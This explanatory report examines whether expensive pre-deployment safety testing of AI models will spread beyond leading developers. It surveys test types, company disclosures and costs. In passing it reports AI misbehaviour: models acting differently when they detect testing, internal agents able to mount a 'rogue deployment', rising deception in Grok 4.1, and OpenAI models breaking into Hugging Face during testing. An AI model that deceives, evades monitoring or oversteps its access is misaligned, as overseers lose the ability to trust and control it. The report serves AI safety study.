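# Will Costly Pre-Deployment Safety Testing of AI Stay with the Leading Developers or Become Standard Practice?

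## What pre-deployment safety testing is and what would count as standard practice

Pre-deployment safety testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. This report is about general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. These models gain their abilities through training on huge amounts of data rather than having them programmed in one at a time, so a developer has to test a new model to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network.

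The leading developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, run long and expensive safety tests before deployment and also let some outsiders test. Many other developers publish little or no such testing. Whether that gap closes depends on money, law and competition, and also on what counts as testing, which can mean a list of questions that a computer marks in an hour or a trial in which biologists work for days.

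### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. First, developers collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from the data. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model behaves as they want. In the last three stages, they build the model into a product with filters, web access and a chat window, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it.

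Safety testing begins before training has finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, describes one company's routine. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and considers the trend across earlier snapshots when it makes its final judgement on the release candidate. One copy is a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers use it because refusals hide the model's knowledge, and determined users often find a way round them.

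Tests that need people are slow, so they start early and run on an earlier version of the model. Anthropic ran these tests for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated tests to show that the later model had similar abilities. This leaves some room for error. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the methods for applying results from one snapshot to another as not yet reliable.

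After testing, someone must decide whether and how to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board provides oversight. A developer can also release a model with safeguards or limit who gets access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky work in biology and hacking, and offered looser filters to vetted users. It gave Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had increased sharply, only to a small number of partners.

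Testing now also matters before internal use, because developers use new models themselves before releasing them to the public. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its staff could use it widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. OpenAI introduced a required evaluation of its Astra model's behaviour before broader internal use.

### The kinds of test, from cheap to expensive

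The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Experts average 22% on it, and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1. The test measures only knowledge, and making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Question sets also stop being useful for comparing models once most models score near the top, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

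Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another AI model, writes the prompts and grades the replies, so a developer can run many tests and pay only for the computation. In its automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found slightly more misbehaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 more readily accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation, but was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, which makes such audits less reliable.

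In an agent test, the model uses tools to work through many steps. Someone has to build the test environment and often recruit people to compare the model with. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Mythos Preview a small set of measurements on unpublished RNA sequences. The model had to work out how sequence relates to function, predict the function of other sequences and design better ones. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it made eight attempts. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market. On both prediction and design, the model's average beat at least three quarters of these people but not the best of them. Anthropic treats this skill as an early sign of the ability to design dangerous sequences, for which it considers the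 skill necessary but not sufficient.

In expert red teaming, specialists test the model themselves. More than a dozen virologists, immunologists, biosecurity researchers and others used Mythos Preview to work through the whole path to a biological weapon, from idea to dissemination. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insight, like that of a world-leading expert). The median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The ratings depend a good deal on who gives them. When chemists later judged Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it a 0.

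Uplift trials address part of this problem by comparing how well people do a risky task with and without the model. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

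Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, averaged 6.6 failures. In an earlier trial, people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. They had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours, which may explain the difference, but with groups this small it may also be chance. The trial also tested only written protocols, and someone with a perfect protocol would still have hard laboratory work to do. Larger and more realistic trials would give firmer answers but cost more, and the Frontier Model Forum already describes studies that simulate a whole threat as extremely resource-intensive and not feasible for every model.

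External testing is done by a government institute or an independent evaluator, which may use the same question sets and agent tasks as the developer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), it complements internal testing by confirming the developer's claims, using independent methods and adding expertise. METR, an independent evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 to judge whether it could automate AI research. It ran a small number of tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

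An audit of the whole process examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The auditor would examine how the company uses models internally, secures its information and makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, of which the lowest matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet technically feasible. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a narrower exercise, the compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own published policy.

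The nearest thing to a real example is a pilot that began in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Testing a finished product would not have addressed that risk. But the pilot covered only one family of risks, so it falls well short of the audit that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

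Developers do not run all of these on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a developer first compares the new model with older ones on automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe, testing can stop there. If not, the developer checks whether the model removes a specific obstacle to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The developer simulates the whole threat only if the model removes every obstacle the developer can identify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly applies scalable automated evaluations to every covered model and uses expert red teaming or outside evaluations as further evidence. Anthropic also reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The lack of an uplift trial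 is therefore not enough to show that a developer is careless, because its model may be too weak to need one.

### Where the practice came from

Red teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, and AI companies had taken it up by 2022. OpenAI had outside specialists probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, including the group that later became METR. At that stage, developers chose what to test and had made no public promises about what they would do if the results were bad.

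Developers promise safety testing in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they do about the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023. Most center on an if-then commitment: if tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will add specified safeguards and security before going on. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries voluntarily agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks covered how often to test, but only seven covered drawing out a model's full abilities. If testers don't do this, a dangerous model can pass.

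These documents have since changed. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, so a once-voluntary promise now has some legal force for some developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five large companies, though fuller, still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

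### Breadth, coverage and depth

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from its first users to the rest of an industry. For safety testing, it has three measures. Breadth is the share of developers that test. Coverage is the share of AI use that runs on tested models. Depth is how demanding the tests are, from a set of questions to an audit of the whole process.

Breadth, coverage and depth can change by different amounts, or in opposite directions. In a hypothetical industry of 30 developers, only three test, but those three serve 80% of all use. Breadth is therefore 10% and coverage is 80%. If 20 small developers that together serve 5% of use start running a free question set, breadth rises to 23 out of 30, about 77%, while coverage rises only to 85%. The average depth of testing among those who test falls, although nobody is testing less than before. A headline about any one of these changes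 would give a false picture of the other two.

Coverage is the natural measure for everyday harms. If a model gives bad medical advice in one conversation out of a thousand, the damage grows with the number of conversations. Coverage matters less for severe harm, because a single user of a single obscure model may be enough to cause it. In the first version of the example, 27 developers do not test. Suppose each developer's model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe that testing would have prevented. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, whether the 27 account for a fifth of all use or a thousandth of it.

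The 1% is an assumption. For severe harm, what matters is how many untested models come near a danger threshold, whatever their market share. A fair objection is that small developers mostly have weaker models, and a model that can barely follow a laboratory protocol endangers nobody, tested or not, so the leading developers' tests cover most of the danger as well as most of the use. But a small developer can copy abilities from a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. If the new model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

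Coverage usually refers to use by customers, so it also leaves out models that a company runs only for itself. METR's pilot examined models of this kind.

These measures help distinguish the two outcomes in the title. If costly testing stays with the leading developers, breadth remains low, and coverage is high only while those companies keep their share of the market. If it becomes standard practice, any developer whose model comes near a danger threshold on the cheap tests would go on to the expensive ones, and releasing such a model without them would be an exception the developer had to explain. Standard practice could not sensibly require an uplift trial for every small model.

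The outcome could also be mixed, with question sets and automated red teaming becoming universal while uplift trials, external testing and audits stay rare. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the most expensive studies periodically, on representative models, and applying the findings to similar models. If that works, a few good trials could serve many developers, and their rarity could be harmless. But if developers with dangerous models run only the question set because everyone else does, breadth and coverage could both approach 100% while the dangerous models are released without the tests they needed.

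## Which developers test their models today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish detailed tests of their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and name outsiders who also tested those models. Elon Musk's company xAI publishes a few benchmark scores. Most other developers publish so little that outsiders can't tell whether they tested for dangerous abilities.

The fullest comparison is the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It covers the five companies above, plus Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. The institute chose these nine mainly for their place on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and their continued investment in leading models, and ensured that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. These companies are much closer to the top of the industry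 than a typical developer, so any share calculated from them will overstate how common testing is across the industry.

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using model documentation, research papers and news reports. They also sent out a survey, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the domains closest to their expertise, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

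These totals mix testing with matters such as whistleblowing policy and military contracts. Testing falls under the risk assessment domain, which has six indicators: dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for eliciting a model's full abilities, uplift trials, independent review of the company's own tests, external testing before release, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Even in this domain, the grades are the opinions of a small panel chosen by an advocacy group. The evidence sheets behind the grades are more useful because they show what each company had published about one flagship model.

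### What the nine companies published

The table condenses the Future of Life Institute's sheets. "Published" means that the company described its tests and their results.

| Developer and model | Biology | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | External testing before release | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Published | Published | Published | Published | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
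| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Published | Published | Published | Published | US and UK government institutes, three named evaluators | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published | Published | Published | Published | Three named evaluators | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Published | Published | Published | Published | Eight named firms | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmarks only | Benchmarks only | Not mentioned | Benchmarks only | Not specified | D- |
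| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, as a measure of skill | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None commissioned | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No public mention | F |

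The top four companies each used their biology tests to make a decision about their model. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists red-team Opus 4.7, ran long agent tests in virology, and concluded that the model needed strong safeguards. OpenAI wrote questions about 52 laboratory protocols and compared GPT-5.5 with twelve people with doctorates. It then treated the model as having "High" capability, a level that triggers extra safeguards. Google compared the results of its expert red teaming with what people could find on the web, and placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold. Meta found that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them.

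xAI gave Grok 4.1 question sets on virology, faulty laboratory protocols, genetic cloning and dual-use chemistry. It did not assign the model a risk level, so a reader cannot tell what score would have delayed the release.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on its own version of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The model solved 96% of them on a single attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models can solve nearly all the problems in tests of this type. Anthropic also had the model try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks and had it look for flaws in widely used software. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported results on Cybench and a set of multiple-choice questions.

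Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic runs CyberGym too, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of the model's skill and drew no conclusion about risk. A company can use such a score to advertise its model, and the benchmark serves as a safety test only if the company has decided beforehand what it will do if the score is high.

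Tests of whether a model can automate AI research are harder for a small company to copy, because the best material comes from a large laboratory's own work. OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its research experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed its senior staff by at least a day. Google ran five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering problems, omitting two that need internet access. Anthropic relied on the trend in its models' general abilities and on its staff's experience with Opus 4.7, and used task scores only as supporting evidence. Outsiders can hardly check Anthropic's method, though it may be sensible when the tasks have become too easy for the model.

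All four also looked for signs of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google, for example, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro four challenges that tested whether it could act undetected and eleven that tested how well it understood its own situation. xAI used one benchmark for lying under pressure and one for flattery. It reported that deception and manipulation had increased in Grok 4.1, but it had set no threshold for either.

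The top companies differ most in external testing. Anthropic named only one outside tester for Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named that institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the evaluators Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its staff had begun using the model widely, while Meta's finished before broad internal use. Google and OpenAI pay some of their testers, and the institute's reviewers thought this limited the testers' independence.

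None of the nine companies published an independent review of its evaluations or an uplift trial of its model in the index. The lack of uplift trials is partly due to which models the index covers. Anthropic ran trials on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the index covers Opus 4.7. Google could cite a laboratory trial with novices by Panoplia Laboratories, which included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. So the leading developers run or support uplift trials only occasionally, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum recommends for its most expensive studies.

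### What "not mentioned" can and cannot show

A company marked "Not mentioned" may have tested its model and kept the results private because they could help an attacker or embarrass the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. Z.ai, however, stated in the survey that it had commissioned no external testing before release. The institute also could not verify the claims of the companies that publish the most, and had to assume that those claims were true.

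Benchmarks that outsiders run on released models suggest that some Chinese developers do more safety work than they document. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that covers violence, fraud, discrimination and other harms, Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 0.98 out of 1, just above GPT-5.5 (0.97) and Opus 4.7 (0.96). On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts that break government rules or company policies, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 led with 0.94. Models don't refuse this consistently by accident, so Alibaba and Z.ai must have trained them to refuse. The companies very probably tested the result too, especially as China requires security assessments of public AI services.

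But a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still answer dangerous expert questions. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a set of expert virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse, and lower scores are better. Opus 4.7 scored 42 and Grok 4.3 scored 44, while GPT-5.5 scored 84. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral models all scored above 98. So the two Chinese models that did best on everyday harms rarely refused these questions, and so did Gemini, whose developer had published extensive biology tests. Filters around a hosted product may still block some answers the model would give, but users who download an open-weight model bypass those filters.

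Chinese companies take part in discussions about testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, among many others. It recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also notes that an industry alliance organised Chinese companies to sign a voluntary safety commitment. The Chinese company papers it cites mostly concern the security of AI systems, data centres and platforms, rather than whether a model could help make a weapon. The report does not represent the official positions of the companies that contributed, so it is weak evidence of what they do before a release.

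### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in the index, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has also called the American debate on AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral will not slow down, as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

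Mistral is best known for open-weight models, and some of the 37 indicators are better suited to companies that host their own models. One is whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards. No developer can prevent this once the weights are public. But any developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the case for testing is stronger when the model cannot be recalled. Openness does not explain Mistral's benchmark results either. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, which scored 0.80 and 0.81 on HELM Safety, against 0.67 for Mistral Large 3. The gap was wider on AIR-Bench, where they scored 0.78 and 0.94 against Mistral's 0.40.

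Open weights let outsiders run any test they like without asking permission, which is an advantage over a closed model. But outsiders can start only after the release, and they cannot tell from the weights what Mistral checked beforehand. Mistral is not especially open about the rest of its work. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, described the Mistral 3 family as "lightweight on openness", and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data.

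In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that flags unsafe text and images. A filter like this can make a product safer, but it does not measure what the model behind it can do.

That gap matters more with Mistral's latest model, the trillion-parameter Large 4. Mistral promotes it as the best open model for cyber defence (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Cyber was also its best result in independent tests, although it trailed several Chinese open models overall (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a company that sells this skill has a particular reason to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation.

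### Newer models since June 2026

The index came out too early to cover Large 4 and many other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, all released by late July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, then launched it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking ability. These interventions added a form of external testing to releases by two companies that already tested more than most.

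Outsiders can also test models whose developers publish nothing. On 1 December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold up against common tricks. That could help a buyer compare a Mistral model with an OpenAI one on the same tests. The index tests only safeguards, though, so a high score does not rule out dangerous abilities.

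### Developers outside the index

Several companies outside the nine have promised to test their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments that a competitor has already made. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company could test more or less than it promises.

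The best evidence on the many smaller developers comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers who upload a model there can add a model card, a page that describes the model and its limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a snapshot of the whole site from July 2024, when it held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. A search of the cards' headings found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar topics in 64,116 of them.

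About 85% of the 64,116 risk sections (54,448) lacked substantive information, and nearly all of these still had the template's request to fill in the risks. The remaining 9,668 make up about 2% of all cards. This overstates how many developers wrote their own risk sections, because developers often copy the card of the model they started from. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in 2024, while the site grew more than tenfold.

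These figures are a poor measure of danger. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of small models and hobby projects that could not help anyone make a weapon, and each counts as much as a model from Meta. Rao and colleagues also counted descriptions of risks, which a developer can write without running any tests. Other developers may have tested their models and reported the results elsewhere.

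In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of hobby projects by examining only the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of them included safety-specific fields. Just over half of the cards (256) contained at least one keyword related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

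Those numbers are much higher than the 2%, but they come from a more lenient method. A card would count whether it reported a biology test in detail or only included a rule against making weapons. The researchers found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Cards also rarely disclosed whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so someone choosing a model often cannot tell where its abilities or safeguards came from.

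How much a model card covered depended mainly on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety terms, while Alibaba's Qwen cards used few. Among these 500 models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered. If users were choosing models for their safety documentation, the most popular models should have had more of it. This is a rough measure, since the companies may publish fuller reports on their own websites, but it offers no sign that user demand is spreading the practice.

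There is much less evidence on start-ups, and almost none on companies that build products on other developers' models. A company that uses GPT-5.5 to run a legal assistant uploads nothing to Hugging Face, so neither study would include it. It benefits from OpenAI's tests of the underlying model, but those tests did not cover the company's own instructions, data and tools. A model that is safe in a chat window may behave differently once it can send emails or move money.

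### Breadth, coverage and depth in late 2026

Testing is moderately widespread among the leading developers and probably very rare among the rest. Of the nine companies in the index, four (44%) published tests in biology, cyber, AI research and misalignment. Including xAI, which published benchmarks, five (56%) published some results on dangerous abilities. There is no good figure for the whole industry. The 2% figure from Hugging Face includes far too many harmless models in its denominator. A better denominator would be the number of developers whose models come near a danger threshold, but nobody can count them while so many models have no published tests.

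Coverage is probably high for hosted chatbots outside China, because ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all run on models from the four companies that publish the most. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured use. Coverage looks lower among open-weight models. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, and Alibaba published no dangerous-capability evaluation even for its flagship. But many of the downloaded Qwen models are small and may not need such an evaluation.

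The number of companies drops sharply as the testing becomes more thorough. Five of the nine published at least benchmark results, and four named external testers. Only Anthropic had recently run its own uplift trials, and those were on models other than the one in the index. No company had published an independent review of its evaluations.

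## What a testing programme costs

The tests that the fewest companies run are also the most expensive. Running a model through a set of questions can cost a few dollars, while a large uplift trial or a thorough audit can cost more than $1 million. The cost of a full programme includes computation, building the tests, expert and laboratory time, and outside auditors. Testing can also lead to work on safeguards and a delayed release, which can cost far more than the tests.

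Some of these costs are fixed, such as building a test, which a developer can then use on one model or on ten. Others, such as computation, recur with every model, snapshot and repeated run. A company with many models and customers can spread the fixed costs much more widely than a start-up with a single product.

### Computation

Most public prices for running tests come from capability tests, which measure how well a model does useful work such as fixing software. These prices are only a guide to what safety tests cost. Both kinds of test use computation in much the same way, but a hacking test also needs a secure environment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

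*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 a run.

Costs vary widely around the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that, on the leaderboard, an attempt at one software repair cost between 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Running one agent through the paper's selected benchmarks cost a median of about $800 in model usage fees. The highest recorded prices for these benchmarks add up to about $7,600. A developer testing its own model pays for chips and electricity instead of the retail fee, so its bill is probably lower.

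Most of the leaderboard's figures come from a single run of each test, and agents' results vary from run to run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, running every test eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Repeated runs matter even more in safety testing, because an attacker can keep trying until the model succeeds. If a model completes a dangerous task 10% of the time, a single run will miss this 90% of the time, and eight runs will still miss it 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

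The tester also has to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches, one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%. Someone who tried only the first would have badly underestimated what an agent could do. Careful testers therefore have to pay to try several scaffolds, including some that turn out to perform poorly.

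The same article gives prices for many capability tests, of which these are a selection:

| Test | What the model has to do | Price of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 problems in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
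| RE-Bench | Work on seven research engineering problems | $140 to $840, for chips alone |
| MLE-Bench | Attempt 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

The last three come closest to safety testing, because a model that is good at machine-learning research might be able to automate AI research. In PaperBench, the model's own work costs about $8,000, and using another model to grade it against 8,316 criteria costs $1,320. Most of the remaining cost is chip time. OpenAI also built a version that costs about $4,200, because many groups could not afford the full one. This version doesn't run the model's code, so it can't test whether the code works.

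These prices are for testing one version of a model. A developer that ran the full PaperBench on five snapshots would pay about $47,500. That is little for a company whose training runs cost many millions, but most universities would struggle to pay it for every new model.

### Building the tests

Before testing can start, someone has to write the questions, check the answers and build the simulated networks. METR (2026) estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a lower range of tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a new benchmark, and a fraction of that for running it on each new model.

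Even a finished benchmark takes work to set up. Kapoor and colleagues found that getting a single benchmark running could take one person a week before they built shared software to run them. They had also spent a significant amount on runs of one customer-service agent when they discovered that test data had leaked into it, and they had to throw away the results.

The software flaws used in cybersecurity tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the rest of the test. One leading developer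 suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money, but it could mean letting the model attack other people's systems.

Building a test is a fixed cost only while the test stays useful. METR points out that models beat most benchmarks within months, while SecureBio expects a benchmark to last a few generations of models. A $400,000 test costs $50,000 per release if it serves eight releases, but $200,000 per release if it serves only two, after which the developer needs a new one.

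### Expert and laboratory time

Many tests compare the model with people. Recruiting them can be cheap when the task is short and needs only a computer. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow websites' rules on automated data collection, recruited 180 people online and paid them $9 each for 20 to 40 minutes. The total was $2,160, including the recruitment site's fees. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people and AI agents writing code together, paid 45 experts about $40 each.

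Studying dangerous work in biology costs much more. Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, spent $1.9 million on an uplift trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work over eight weeks, with or without AI models. That is about $12,400 per participant, roughly a thousand times the figure for *ScrapeBench*. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the laboratory tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting the participants.

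METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, argues that money is less of a barrier than finding people who can manage such a study. The $1.9 million is, after all, less than the estimate for LAB-Bench. This argument is convincing for a company like Google, which could easily pay for such a trial, but less so for a start-up.

Recruiting participants can be a large job in itself. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of how much a pre-release model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After vetting every registration by hand, they had 527 usable red teams across the four fields.

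Smaller trials cost much less. The 18 biologists in the main comparison for Claude Mythos Preview had 16 hours each, or 288 hours in total. At an assumed $150 an hour, their pay would come to $43,200, not including the cost of designing the trial and grading the protocols. But halving the margin of error would take about four times as many people. SecureBio estimates that an uplift study would cost millions if it had enough participants to give a reliable answer, and considers tiny laboratory studies hardly better than anecdotes.

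Most of the cost of a large trial is fixed. According to METR, once the participants are in place, giving some of them a different model is straightforward, so it makes more sense to test several models together than to run a new trial for each release. A trial is also usually too slow for a single release. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still a good guide. At the price of the first trial, that would cost $3.8 million a year, which companies could share.

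METR accepts the delay only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release. For an open-weight model, a trial that finishes months after release is too late. A small developer of open-weight models may therefore have the strongest reason to run an early trial but the least money to pay for it.

### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 the cost of an audit at each of their four levels of assurance. They put the lowest level at $300,000 to $600,000 and the second at $1 million or more. The top two could cost several million dollars a year. The researchers called these loose estimates, with "very high uncertainty". The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the estimates for them can't be checked against actual costs.

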